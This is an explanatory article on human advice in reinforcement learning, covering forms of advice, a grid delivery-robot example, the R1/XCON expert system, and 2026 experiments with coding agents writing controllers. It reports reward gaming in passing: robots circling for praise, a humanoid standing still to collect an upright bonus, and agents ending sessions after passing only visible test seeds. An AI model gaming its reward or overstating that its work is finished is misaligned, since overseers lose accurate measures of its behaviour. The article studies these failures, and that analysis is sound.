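# Human advice about how to act for reinforcement learning, and why good policies are hard to write by hand

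## Policies, rewards and the kinds of advice people can give

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Its designers can tell it what to achieve by writing a reward function, which scores situations or actions. The agent then tries to maximise these scores over time. Designers can instead tell the agent how to act by supplying a policy, which specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent can be in.

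A complete policy is often hard to write by hand, so researchers have looked for ways to get one from a person piece by piece, through instructions, demonstrations, corrections and praise. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey by Najar and Chetouani (2020), traces this idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that a machine might be taught much as a child is, and to John McCarthy, who in 1959 described an "Advice Taker" that would learn from what people told it. The person who gives this input is called the adviser (or teacher, trainer, expert or mentor in some papers), and the policy the adviser follows, or would follow if asked, is the advice policy.

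### A delivery robot on a grid

For example, a robot might deliver parcels on a floor divided into a five-by-five grid of squares. It starts at the western end of the middle row and has to reach a door at the eastern end. The square halfway between them has a staircase leading down, which the robot cannot climb back up.

Each square is a state, which describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The robot has four actions, which move it one square north, south, east or west. The reward function gives 1 when the robot arrives at the door and 0 otherwise. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward for the first move. The shortest safe route goes round the staircase in six moves, so its return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

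A policy for this robot lists one action for each of the 23 squares where it must choose. There are 4²³ possible policies, about 70 trillion, even on a floor this small.

The value of a square, V(s), is the robot's expected return from there if it follows a given policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is its expected return if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. The difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action. Under the best policy, the square just west of the staircase has a value of 0.66. Going north or south from there has an advantage of zero, since both start a shortest safe route. Going back west adds two moves and has an advantage of −0.12. Going east, onto the staircase, has an advantage of −0.66, because the return is then zero.

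Regret is the reward a reference policy would have collected minus the reward the learner collects. A robot that takes eight moves earns 0.48, so its regret against the best policy is 0.11. A robot that falls has a regret of 0.59 on that delivery and on every later one, because it can no longer make deliveries.

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. In Q-learning, a standard method, the robot keeps a table of estimated action values, here 92 numbers, and after each move from s to s′ with reward r it makes the correction

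Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α is a learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Most of the time the robot takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then it tries a random one. Suppose every entry starts at zero and α is 0.5. The robot has nothing to go by and wanders until it happens to step through the door, at which point a single entry rises to 0.5. The next time it moves into the square it had entered the door from, the entry for that earlier move rises to 0.225. The estimates spread backwards from the door in this way, one square at a time.

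One reason to want advice is that trial and error is slow, and it can be hopelessly slow on problems with many more than 25 states. Another is that some errors cannot be undone. If the robot rolls down the stairs on its third move, it can't make any more moves to learn from. It hasn't even learned that the stairs are bad, because the entry for that move is still zero. Theorists use the word "trap" for a situation from which an agent can never recover the lost long-run reward.

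*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar grid, with pits of lava in place of a staircase. A human checks each move before it takes effect. The human blocks any move that would end in lava, leaves the agent where it was and gives it a penalty of at least 200, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The agent learns to avoid the blocked move without ever carrying it out.

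### The forms of human input

The table sets out six forms that human input can take, with what each requires of the person.

| Form of input | What the person must know | What the person does for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Which situations will arise, what to do in each, and how the robot senses and moves | Writes, before the robot starts, "if the staircase is the next square east, go north" |
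| Advice on single actions | The right move in the present square | Says "north" when the robot stands just west of the staircase |
| Demonstration | How to do the whole task with the robot's controls | Steers the robot round the staircase to the door while it records the route |
| Takeover | When an attempt is going wrong, and how to rescue it | Watches the robot drive itself, seizes the controls as it turns towards the staircase, then hands them back |
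| Evaluative feedback | Whether the last move was a good one | Presses "good" after the robot turns north |
| Preference comparison | Which of two pieces of behaviour is better | Watches two recorded attempts and picks one |

Najar and Chetouani use the word "advice" more narrowly than this, only for signals that a teacher gives without carrying out the task, which excludes demonstrations. They separate general advice, which the teacher can give before learning starts, from contextual advice, which depends on the state the robot is in. They call contextual advice guidance if it is about the next action and feedback if it is about the last one. They count preference comparisons as evaluative feedback and have no category for takeovers. Their closest category is the "corrective demonstration", in which the teacher redoes a sequence that the robot got wrong. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback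 for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a later paper, sorts input by the person's intention, chiefly to evaluate, to instruct or to describe.

The forms of advice differ most in how much they leave for the robot to find out. Najar and Chetouani arrange them on a spectrum from learning with no help, through evaluative feedback, corrections, guidance and instructions, to demonstrations, where the person controls the robot outright. As the person takes more control, the robot explores less and the person does more work. Saying "good" or "bad" takes little effort, but unlike an instruction, it does not identify the best action, so the robot must keep trying after a "bad".

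A person who writes a rule decides when it applies, which takes some expertise in the task, the environment and the robot. Giving a single instruction such as "north" takes much less expertise, but the robot then has to work out whether the instruction was about the staircase, that one square, or some other circumstance, such as the day of the week.

Demonstrations and takeovers also involve different assumptions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a demonstration as a sample from the expert's policy, which is generally assumed to be optimal by the expert's own standards, and a correction only as an improvement on what the robot did. Takeovers also provide data from states that a good demonstrator would never reach. Another method, DAgger, collects such data by letting the robot act and asking the expert afterwards what they would have done in each state it reached.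 *BEE* (2026), a paper on training robots with human intervention, contrasts DAgger with takeovers and points out that DAgger needs an expert who is always available.

### Advice about the policy and information about the reward

"Go north here" is policy-level advice, meaning advice about how to act. "Reaching the door is worth 1" is information about the reward, and the robot must still work out how to get there. Some input does not fit clearly into either category. The standard example is a person saying "good" after an action.

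Suppose the robot counts each "good" as a reward of 1, and the person says it after every move that brings the robot nearer to the door. When the robot is next to the door, going through earns it 2 (one for the praise, one for the delivery) and ends the episode. If it instead steps back and forward forever, it earns praise on every second move, for a discounted total of about 4.7. The robot therefore gets more reward by never delivering the parcel. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work that found that such "positive reward cycles" often result from treating human feedback as reward. A designer can prevent them with potential-based shaping, which gives each square s a fixed score φ(s) and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. Stepping back then loses the added reward that stepping forward earned,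 and the best policy stays the same. A person giving praise by hand would have to track it very carefully to get the same result.

"Good" can instead be a label on the policy, meaning that the action was right in that square. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes one such method, Advise, which assumes that the trainer's labels are correct with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8 and the robot starts with even odds that going north is right, one "good" raises the odds to 4 to 1 and a second raises them to 16 to 1. Because praise changes the robot's estimate of which action is right and isn't itself a reward, the robot can't collect reward by going in circles for more praise.

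MacGlashan and colleagues prefer a third reading, in which "good" describes the action's advantage over what the learner usually does. The same move can then deserve praise or blame, depending on the learner's habits. Suppose a robot is in the square west of the staircase and acts well everywhere else. A step back west is a large improvement (an advantage of +0.53) if the robot usually rolls east from that square and falls, but a small mistake (−0.12) if it usually goes north. Their experiment suggests that trainers do judge actions relative to the learner's past behaviour.

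Najar and Chetouani conclude that methods that apply human feedback directly to the policy have generally outperformed those that add it to the reward or to the action values. They explain that a remark about the last move doesn't indicate how far away the goal is, whereas a proper action value does. In a recent review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) calls the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward the central theoretical contribution of this line of work.

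Every form of human input, including instructions and demonstrations, can reasonably be treated as evidence about the reward instead. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models each input as a choice from a set of options. The probability that the person picks option c is proportional to exp(β·r(c)), where r(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that c stands for and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For example, someone who switches the robot off as it rolls towards the staircase could have done nothing, so the robot can infer that standing still has a higher reward than what it was about to do.

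When the building changes, a robot that has inferred a dislike of staircases can plan a new route, but one that has learned only "north in this square" has nothing to apply on another floor. Inferring the reward requires the additional assumptions that people choose roughly in line with it and that the robot knows what their options were. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about the options can lead to worse inferences.

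Comparisons are ambiguous in the same way. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two clips from a grid task in which each step has a reward of −1. Both clips last two steps, so both score −2. One follows an optimal route and has a regret of zero, while the other wastes its moves and has a regret of 4. If people compare the rewards inside the clips, they should be indifferent. If they compare the quality of the decisions, the model that Knox and colleagues favour predicts that they pick the first clip about 98% of the time. Under the second account, a preference comparison contains a good deal of information about how to act, although most algorithms use it to fit a reward function.

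### What a usable advice policy needs

A learner can rely on human input, in any form, only if the advice policy behind it covers the situations the learner will meet, avoids irreversible errors, is consistent, and does not take too much human time. Algorithms that learn from advice assume much of this, but whether human advisers meet these conditions is an empirical question.

Demonstrations easily leave some states uncovered. One demonstration of the northern route shows the robot what to do in 6 of its 23 squares. If a wheel slips and the robot ends up south of the staircase, it has no example to follow.

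The squares also differ in importance. In 19 of them, a wrong move wastes a little time. In the four that border the staircase, it can send the robot down the stairs and destroy it, so an adviser who is right 95% of the time may be excellent or useless depending on where the errors occur. The form of the advice matters too, because "bad" comes after the move, too late to prevent a fall. An adviser can prevent one only by giving an instruction in advance, blocking the move, or making the decision when the robot hands it over, which theorists call delegation.

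An imperfect adviser can still prevent disasters. Abel and colleagues consider one whose estimates of the action values are all within β of the truth (a different β from the one above), and who blocks every action whose estimated value is more than 2β below the highest estimate. The adviser never blocks the best action, because it underrates that action by at most β and overrates any other by at most β. By the same reasoning, every action it allows is at most 4β worse than the best. If β is 0.1, this adviser always blocks the step on to the staircase. Abel and colleagues state the 4β limit for the agent's policy as a whole, but their proof establishes it for one action at a time, and small losses can add up over a long route.

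Consistency matters because the learner has to combine many pieces of advice. Passing the staircase to the north or to the south is equally good, but a robot that averages the two steering directions will drive straight at it. Human corrections are also noisy. *OHP-RL* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, notes that recent work has begun to recognise that interventions can be suboptimal. Metz and colleagues hypothesise that comparisons between observed behaviours are the most consistent form of input and that demonstrations are among the least consistent, because a demonstrator chooses from a vast range of possible routes.

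Human time is the hardest of the four to save. Abel and colleagues judged that using a real person would take a huge amount of work and slow training unacceptably, so they wrote programs to play the human's part. People are also slow to respond. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, while human feedback typically lags the event by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so a "good" arrives between 6 and 24 decisions late and the algorithm has to correct for the delay. Takeovers require more human time than the seconds spent at the controls, because the supervisor has to watch every delivery, including those in which nothing goes wrong. *UniIntervene++* (2026) addresses this by training a second agent to decide when to intervene and what correction to make, and keeps the human only as a backup.

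## Why good policies are hard to write down: the arguments and the expert-system record

An adviser who could write out a good policy in advance would not need to watch the learner. Four arguments suggest that this is seldom possible: a policy has to cover too many situations, people cannot put much of what they know into words, special cases outnumber ordinary ones, and a policy's own mistakes lead to situations that its author never considered. The first argument is the weakest. Much of the evidence on the other three comes from expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that stored an expert's knowledge as written rules. The best documented is R1, which worked out how to assemble computers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC).

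### The size of a policy

Specifying one of the delivery robot's 70 trillion possible policies takes 46 bits. Specifying the reward function takes only two numbers, the door's position and the reward of 1 that the robot earns there. The position takes fewer than five bits, since the floor has 25 squares. On a floor of 101 by 101 squares, with one door and one staircase, the table of actions has 10,199 entries, but the reward function still takes only two numbers.

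*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), a paper on working out someone's reward function from their behaviour, contains the best-known statement of this argument. It calls the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018). Transfer matters here as much as brevity, since a list of moves through a building is of little use once the building changes.

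The delivery robot's reward is short partly because it leaves out details such as the staircase, which the robot has to discover for itself. Many tasks have no short reward. The Gradient gives the example of driving, where the designer would have to list every behaviour that matters and decide how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents inverse reinforcement learning as a way to avoid specifying a reward by hand.

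A good policy does not reveal a unique reward, either. Suppose the actions in each state are relabelled so that the policy always takes action 1. Ng and Russell proved that this policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. Here R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P₁ and Pₐ hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the two actions. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of state values, so the condition means that action 1 never leads, on average, to a less valuable state than action a does. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test for any policy. Ng and Russell therefore had to choose among the rewards that pass, and they looked for one that separates the best action clearly from the next best and is nonzero in only a few states. The rewards their method finds are short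 partly because it prefers short ones.

The more serious fault in the size argument is that it counts the entries in a table, but a policy doesn't have to be written as a table. Three clauses are enough for the delivery robot: at the eastern edge, go towards the door; if the staircase is the next square east, go north; otherwise, go east. This rule gives a best action in all 23 squares, and in all 10,199 squares of the larger floor if the staircase is in the middle and the door is at the eastern end of the middle row. A good policy may therefore be short even when the number of possible policies is vast.

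Simulated walking is a harder case. Most researchers had trained neural networks for it. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) instead used linear policies in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. A linear policy multiplies the current sensor readings by a fixed table of numbers, M, to get the force for each motor. M has 16 entries for the simplest body, a swimmer with two motors and eight readings, and more than 6,000 for the most complex, a humanoid.

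They found the numbers by trial and error. Starting with every entry at zero, they drew a set of random changes δ, ran the simulation with each change added to M and then with it subtracted, and moved M towards the changes that had earned more reward:

M ← M + (α / bσ) Σ [r(M + νδ) − r(M − νδ)] δ.

Here ν sets the size of the trial changes, α sets the size of the step, b is the number of changes used and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards collected. The humanoid also required rescaling the sensor readings. The swimmer reached its target score after 100 simulated attempts on average, while the humanoid took about 142,600. The best humanoid policies scored over 11,500, more than any earlier published result. Linear policies matched or beat much more complicated policies on most of the tasks, though on one running task a neural network method scored more than twice as much.

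The swimmer's policy would fit on one line of this page, but no person would know which 16 numbers to write. The difficulty here lies in finding the policy and has little to do with its length. The numbers also have to be precise, since even late in training a small random change could make a high-scoring humanoid fall over early.

High scores did not always mean good walking, however. On some runs the humanoid hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. The standard reward also gave it 5 points for every time step it stayed upright, so standing still for 1,000 steps earned almost 5,000 points, and the search kept finding policies that stood still. Mania and colleagues had to subtract this bonus during training. Recht later wrote, in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), that these benchmarks seem to be more about exploiting approximations in the simulator than learning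 reasonable ways to walk. The experiment is good evidence that simple policies can score well on this reward, but it also shows that a short reward function can favour the wrong behaviour.

### Knowledge that people cannot state

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the second argument in 1966 when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, less sharply the faster the bicycle is going. Every competent rider follows this short policy, but few could state it, and a beginner who reads it still falls off. The Gradient similarly argues that anyone can see whether a simulated figure is running properly, but that it is almost impossible to write down the control sequence that would make it run.

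Builders of expert systems had to get knowledge out of people anyway. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes how the interesting behaviour of most of these systems depends on knowledge that experts have articulated and engineers have stored explicitly. *Prospects for Expert Systems in CAD* (Stefik and de Kleer, 1983) describes the usual procedure. An engineer interviews the expert while the expert solves sample problems, and turns the answers into if-then rules. The program then attempts new problems, and the engineer updates the rules wherever its results differ from the expert's. The engineer and the expert each had to become familiar with the other's field, and a system generally took several person-years to build.

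The difficulty of getting rules from experts became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Edward Feigenbaum used the word "bottleneck" for it in the 1970s, after working on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. The problem remained with EMYCIN, which its builders made by removing the medical rules from MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections. Other developers could reuse the part that reasoned with rules, but they still had to get the rules for each new subject from people who knew it.

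The most detailed record of how this went is for R1, a program that configured orders for DEC's VAX-11/780 computer. Customers chose from about 420 components, and a typical system had around 90. Almost every order was different, and many lacked parts that the machine needed. Someone had to work out what was missing and where everything should go, and DEC's several earlier attempts to automate the job had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who built R1, tells its history in *The Formative Years* (1981).

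R1's rules are policy-level statements about what to do next. One applies when R1 is placing modules in a box, has picked a module that connects terminals but has not yet given it panel space, and has found a suitable place with enough free slots. R1 should then check the panel space.

McDermott wrote the first version of R1 after a DEC engineer had tutored him for a few days, with the help of two manuals and some telephone calls. It had about 250 rules, took about three person-months and could configure simple orders. To improve it, he gave R1 harder orders and showed the results to DEC's experts. When an expert found a mistake, McDermott and the expert discussed when R1's action was wrong and what it should have done. One discussion usually produced several rules, because the mistake reminded the expert of other situations.

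He concluded that the experts could apparently supply this knowledge only when a mistake by the program showed them what was missing. They also misjudged when they had finished. For two parts of the task, they swore they had told him everything, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures. He later had to replace the procedures with about 25 rules.

This supports a weaker claim than Polanyi's. Once DEC's experts saw a bad configuration, they could explain what was wrong with it and what to do instead. Their knowledge was hard to recall on demand, but most of it could be put into words. This is a reason to expect people to give better advice when they are looking at a particular situation than when they are writing rules in advance. There is less reason to expect this for skills like cycling, where experts may not be able to describe the correction either.

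### Exceptions

When McDermott finished the prototype in April 1979, it had 250 rules, and he guessed that this was about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750. Handling special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task, which surprised him because the prototype had already been configuring systems correctly.

When two rules applied and one had all the conditions of the other plus at least one more, R1 chose the more specific rule. In the same way, the delivery robot's "if the staircase is the next square east, go north" overrides "go east". An author can therefore add an exception without rewriting the general rule, as long as somebody notices that the exception exists.

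The two-to-one ratio is only rough, because some of the apparent exceptions were ordinary cases that nobody had yet described well. In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in a newer version of its programming language and cut it to about 500 rules, even though the new version could do slightly more. About 100 of the old rules had been needless checks, and better notation removed another 50. Another 150 went because they were redundant, one general rule could replace several, or there was a simpler way to do the job.

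An average order took R1 about 1,000 steps, with about three possible paths at each, which makes roughly 10⁴⁷⁷ possible sequences. R1 still handled orders fairly well with 750 rules, which is more evidence against the size argument. But over 1,000 steps, even rare errors have many chances to occur.

DEC tested R1 in October and November 1979 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the results, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of these were at a finer level of detail than DEC's human configurers worked out. If each mistake was one wrong step, R1 went wrong about once in 4,000 steps.

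That was not reliable enough. DEC expected R1 to get at least 90% of orders right soon after the trial. With 1,000 steps in each order and independent errors, this requires fewer than one error in about 9,500 steps. From May to December 1980, staff at the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports were split fairly evenly among five causes: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, faulty input, and complaints where R1 had been right. Wrong and missing rules together would then account for problems in roughly 16% of orders.

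McDermott explained that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. A trial of 50 orders is too small to find rare exceptions. A special case that turns up in one order in a hundred has a 60% chance of not appearing in the trial.

### Mistakes that lead to new situations

The feedback argument is that a policy's mistakes lead to situations that would not otherwise arise, and that its author may not have covered. A good driver who writes down how to steer will mostly describe a car near the middle of its lane, because that is where their own car stays. If the written rule steers slightly too far to the right, the car ends up at the edge of the road, where the rule may be useless. That makes another error more likely, so errors can compound over a long journey.

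R1 could in principle have had this problem, because where a component may go depends on where R1 has put the earlier ones. McDermott expected to need rules that would recognise when a configuration was going wrong and correct it. He never needed them, because the parts could be taken in an order that let R1, with enough knowledge, place each one correctly the first time.

R1's task was more forgiving than most. Nothing moved while R1 worked, and the plant's former configurer checked its diagrams before technicians built anything, so a mistake usually led only to some extra checking. R1 is therefore weak evidence about whether people can write policies that recover from their own errors. In the walking experiments, the body keeps moving after every mistake, so a slightly wrong table of numbers could cause a fall.

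R1 did create one situation that its author had not considered. About 20% of the orders that reached the plants were incomplete, and R1 added the missing parts. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that this made the output less useful. The plant normally assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, and it could not build from a diagram that included parts nobody had ordered. The complaint shocked McDermott, since adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building R1. The solution was to have R1 configure incomplete orders twice, once with the extra parts and once without, which took about 50 new rules and less than a person-month. More careful rule-writing would not have prevented the problem, because the mistake was about what the plant's staff wanted, and a learner rewarded for "complete systems" would have made it too.

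### Keeping the rules up to date

R1, which DEC renamed XCON, kept growing after it went into use. The main account of those years is "R1 Revisited" (1984), by Judith Bachant and McDermott. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned web history, reports that paper's figures. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), gives the system's size in 1987.

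| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | about 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | McDermott |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | KubeDojo, from "R1 Revisited" |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | KubeDojo, from "R1 Revisited" |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

R1 gained rules partly because it was given more to do, so its growth is not a count of forgotten exceptions. Of the 350 or so rules it gained in the second half of 1980, about 100 supplied knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 gave it new abilities, such as planning the layout of cabinets in a room or following a particular customer's wishes. DEC also later used it for many more kinds of computer.

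The rules also went out of date. Soloway and colleagues report that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 12 every working day. They describe the system's performance as satisfactory but say that it was becoming harder to change. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier. In 1980 DEC had already planned for a group of 12 people to look after R1, and each of its programmers needed about three months to become proficient in R1's rule language. Polit, a member of DEC's AI staff, judges in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Some developers now claim that coding agents, language models that write and repair programs by themselves, have cut this cost sharply.

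By most accounts R1 was worth the expense. Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, though the page gives no source for these figures. The record therefore does not rule out writing good policies by hand, but R1 was expensive to write, and it handled a narrow task in which experts could check every result on paper.

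R1's record is also that of a project that survived. McDermott thought that DEC would probably never have adopted R1 if he had started with the company's PDP-11 computers, as he and DEC almost did. Those computers had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. Projects that failed at that stage left much less to study. Nobody built a learning system for the same task to compare with R1.

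It is also hard to draw lessons from R1 because its rules mixed two kinds of knowledge. Some of it was about how to act, such as which part to place next, but much of it was about computers, such as which parts fit together. A planner or learner with a perfect reward function would have needed the knowledge about computers too. The yearly changes to the rules came largely from new products, which people would still have had to describe if they had used a reward function.

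AT&T later separated the two more cleanly in a program for configuring telephone equipment, described in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993). Its knowledge base consists mostly of statements about what makes a product valid. For example, two kinds of circuit board share the seven slots on one shelf, so the shelf can hold at most seven of these boards in total. The program used the same statements to produce configurations and to check ones that people had made by hand. Product experts could read the statements with a little help, and often corrected them. This is the developers' assessment of their own system, but it suggests that experts find it easier to say what a correct result is than to spell out every step towards it. The knowledge still went out of date almost as fast as it had at DEC, with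 the rate of change approaching 40–50% a year for some of AT&T's products.

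## Experiments in which coding agents write the policy

People wrote and patched R1's rules by hand. In 2026 several research groups gave this kind of work to coding agents. Many attempts failed, but the resulting policies often matched neural networks trained by reinforcement learning and sometimes beat them. Almost all of these experiments ran in simulators, where an agent can see its score and try again as often as its budget allows.

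### Heuristic learning

Weng (2026) called this approach heuristic learning in the blog post *Learning Beyond Gradients*. Weng maintains EnvPool, a library that runs game simulators, and wanted lightweight scripts that could play the games well enough to test the library. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, then running GPT-5.4, wrote the scripts.

Weng first asked Codex for a strategy for the Atari game Breakout and got a mediocre one. The results improved when Weng asked Codex to test what each action did, write code to locate the objects in the game, write the policy, play full games, log the scores and record videos. Codex then looked for the cause of each failure, edited the code, simplified it and checked that the score had not dropped. As in reinforcement learning, the policy improves through feedback, but each update changes the program's code instead of a network's weights.

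In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Codex's first version followed the obvious policy of moving the paddle to where the ball will land, and scored 99. A later version reached 387, and three further changes took it to 864, the highest possible score.

| Score | What was going wrong | What Codex changed | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
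| 387 | The ball had settled into a loop that hit no more bricks | After 1,024 steps without a reward, aim up to 12 pixels to one side of the landing point | 507 |
| 507 | The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls | For these balls, aim three steps ahead of the ball, not six | 839 |
| 839 | Late in the game, the sideways aim pulled the paddle out of position | Reduce the sideways aim as the ball approaches, and allow for a small delay in the paddle's movement | 864 |

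Each change is an exception to the general rule, and Codex found each one by studying a failure. McDermott had extended R1 in much the same way, but he needed DEC's experts to spot the mistakes. In Breakout, Codex could tell from the score that something was wrong and then use the recordings to see what it was. Weng suggests that at 387 points a human programmer might have kept trying to make the paddle more accurate, which was not the problem.

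Weng then ran the routine unattended on 57 Atari games, 342 runs in all. On a scale where 1 is a human player's score, the written policies that used the screen image had a median score of 0.32 after a million steps of play and 0.81 after 9.7 million. Two implementations of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, scored much lower at a million steps but slightly higher at 10 million, with 0.88 and 0.92. This comparison doesn't count the computing that Codex used.

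The approach clearly failed on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to make a long series of precisely timed moves before earning any points. One run scored 400 by replaying a fixed list of 86 manoeuvres, almost regardless of what was on the screen. Such a list is closer to a recording than to a policy, and is no help once something goes differently. Weng concludes that such games need programs that can search, remember and recover, and doubts that code without a neural network could handle complex vision.

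In Weng's simulated walking experiments, a four-legged robot scored 3,162 with rules for a rhythmic gait. The score passed 6,000 only after Codex added a planner that tests dozens of small adjustments in a copy of the simulator before every step. Such a policy needs an accurate simulator whenever it acts, which a robot outside the laboratory may not have.

### ControlHarbor

Weng's post reports one person's experiments, with few repeats outside the Atari runs. *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test, run in November. It gave coding agents 44 tasks on 13 simulated systems, ranging from a pendulum to a line of 20 vehicles and a walking humanoid. Each agent had one hour to write a single Python file that turns sensor readings into actions. The rules prohibited neural networks and gradient-based learning.

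Agents could test their controllers on five visible seeds, which are random starting conditions. The grader then tested the controllers on different seeds (40 for the walking robots) and required success on at least 90%. Wei and colleagues ran 330 sessions with three of Anthropic's models (Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5), and 215 passed. Nearly every session on the simpler systems passed.

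The hardest comparison was between written controllers and trained policies on three walking robots. To pass, a written controller had to cover a set distance and earn at least 90% of the trained policy's return.

| Robot | Distance required | Trained policy's return | Sessions that passed | Best written controller's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 18 m | 3,532 | 1 of 9 | 3,450 |
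| Walker (two legs) | 20 m | 4,701 | 3 of 9 | 5,265 |
| Humanoid | 15 m | 5,579 | 3 of 9 | 6,315 |

The agents could match a trained policy on every robot, but most attempts failed. The humanoid's trained policy was also a fairly weak baseline. Wei and colleagues trained it themselves for 1.8 million steps, and it never covered the 15 metres.

The hopper pass and two of the three walker passes used linear policies much like those of Mania and colleagues, with a clock added to time the steps. The agents wrote a search program that found the numbers in these policies by trial and error, rather than working them out by reasoning. All three humanoid passes used published walking methods. One of these, SIMBICON, dates from 2007 and moves the body through a short cycle of poses while adjusting the swinging leg to keep balance.

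Controllers that agents had written only for speed were fragile. Wei and colleagues re-ran them with a torso 20% heavier, friction 30% lower, motors 20% weaker or gravity 10% stronger. The best walker controller fell in every trial under each of the four changes. All three humanoid controllers fell in every trial with weaker motors, and in every trial with a 75-newton push. Ordinary trained policies were fragile too. The one for the hopper fell in every trial under two of the four changes.

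Another task required both speed and robustness on the humanoid, and two of nine sessions passed it, both with SIMBICON. Their controllers scored 6,027 and 5,624. In the re-runs they stayed up and moved forward in at least 94% of trials under every change, including the push. A policy trained under randomly varied physics and pushes failed the task because it often did not get far enough. Wei and colleagues' ordinary trained policy also passes, because they built the task from disturbances it already survived, so the result is only limited evidence that written controllers beat reinforcement learning. The written controllers did do better than that policy with weaker motors, where it succeeded in only 62.5% of trials.

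Pushes of 100 newtons reversed the result. All nine sessions failed, and the best controller an agent wrote got through 67.5% of trials. A policy trained with pushes, varied physics, sensor noise and delays got through 95%. When the test combined these pushes with varied physics, sensor noise and delays, neither approach passed.

Agents also misjudged when they had finished. In 42 of the 115 failed sessions, the controller had passed its last test on the visible seeds. Passing a few trials doesn't rule out a high failure rate. If a controller succeeds in all of n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 7% for 40 trials but 45% for five. DEC's 50-order trial of R1 had a similar weakness.

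The experiment shows that agents can write these controllers, but its pass rates are only rough estimates of how often they succeed, because most tasks had three sessions per model and most comparisons used a single trained policy.

### Reading the simulator's source code

In Weng's Atari runs, Codex was not allowed to read the games' source code. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the agent the simulator's code from the start. This code specifies what every action does and what earns a reward. An agent that read the code of the delivery robot's simulator could learn about the staircase without sending the robot down it.

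Zhang and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-6 Astra three times on each of 16 tasks in which it could also practise. The tasks were small battles in the game StarCraft, exercises in coordinating several agents, navigation on grids, and two-dimensional landing and walking. The finished policies received only the observations a trained policy would receive. The table gives results for six of the tasks, as success rates for StarCraft and the grids and as returns for the others.

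| Task | Standard RL | Written, without source | Written, with source | Steps to target, standard RL | Steps to target, written with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3 units against 5 | 70% | 100% | 100% | 1,617,569 | 19,409 |
| StarCraft, corridor map | 0% | 94% | 99% | never reached | 47,744 |
| StarCraft, 8 units against 9 | 95% | 79% | 85% | 490,910 | 27,413 (2 of 3 runs) |
| Grid with a locked door | 0% | 100% | 100% | never reached | 1,789 |
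| Lunar lander, no wind | 228 | 291 | 290 | 2,133,333 | 20,316 |
| Two-legged walker | 209 | 236 | 296 | 633,333 | 529,773 |

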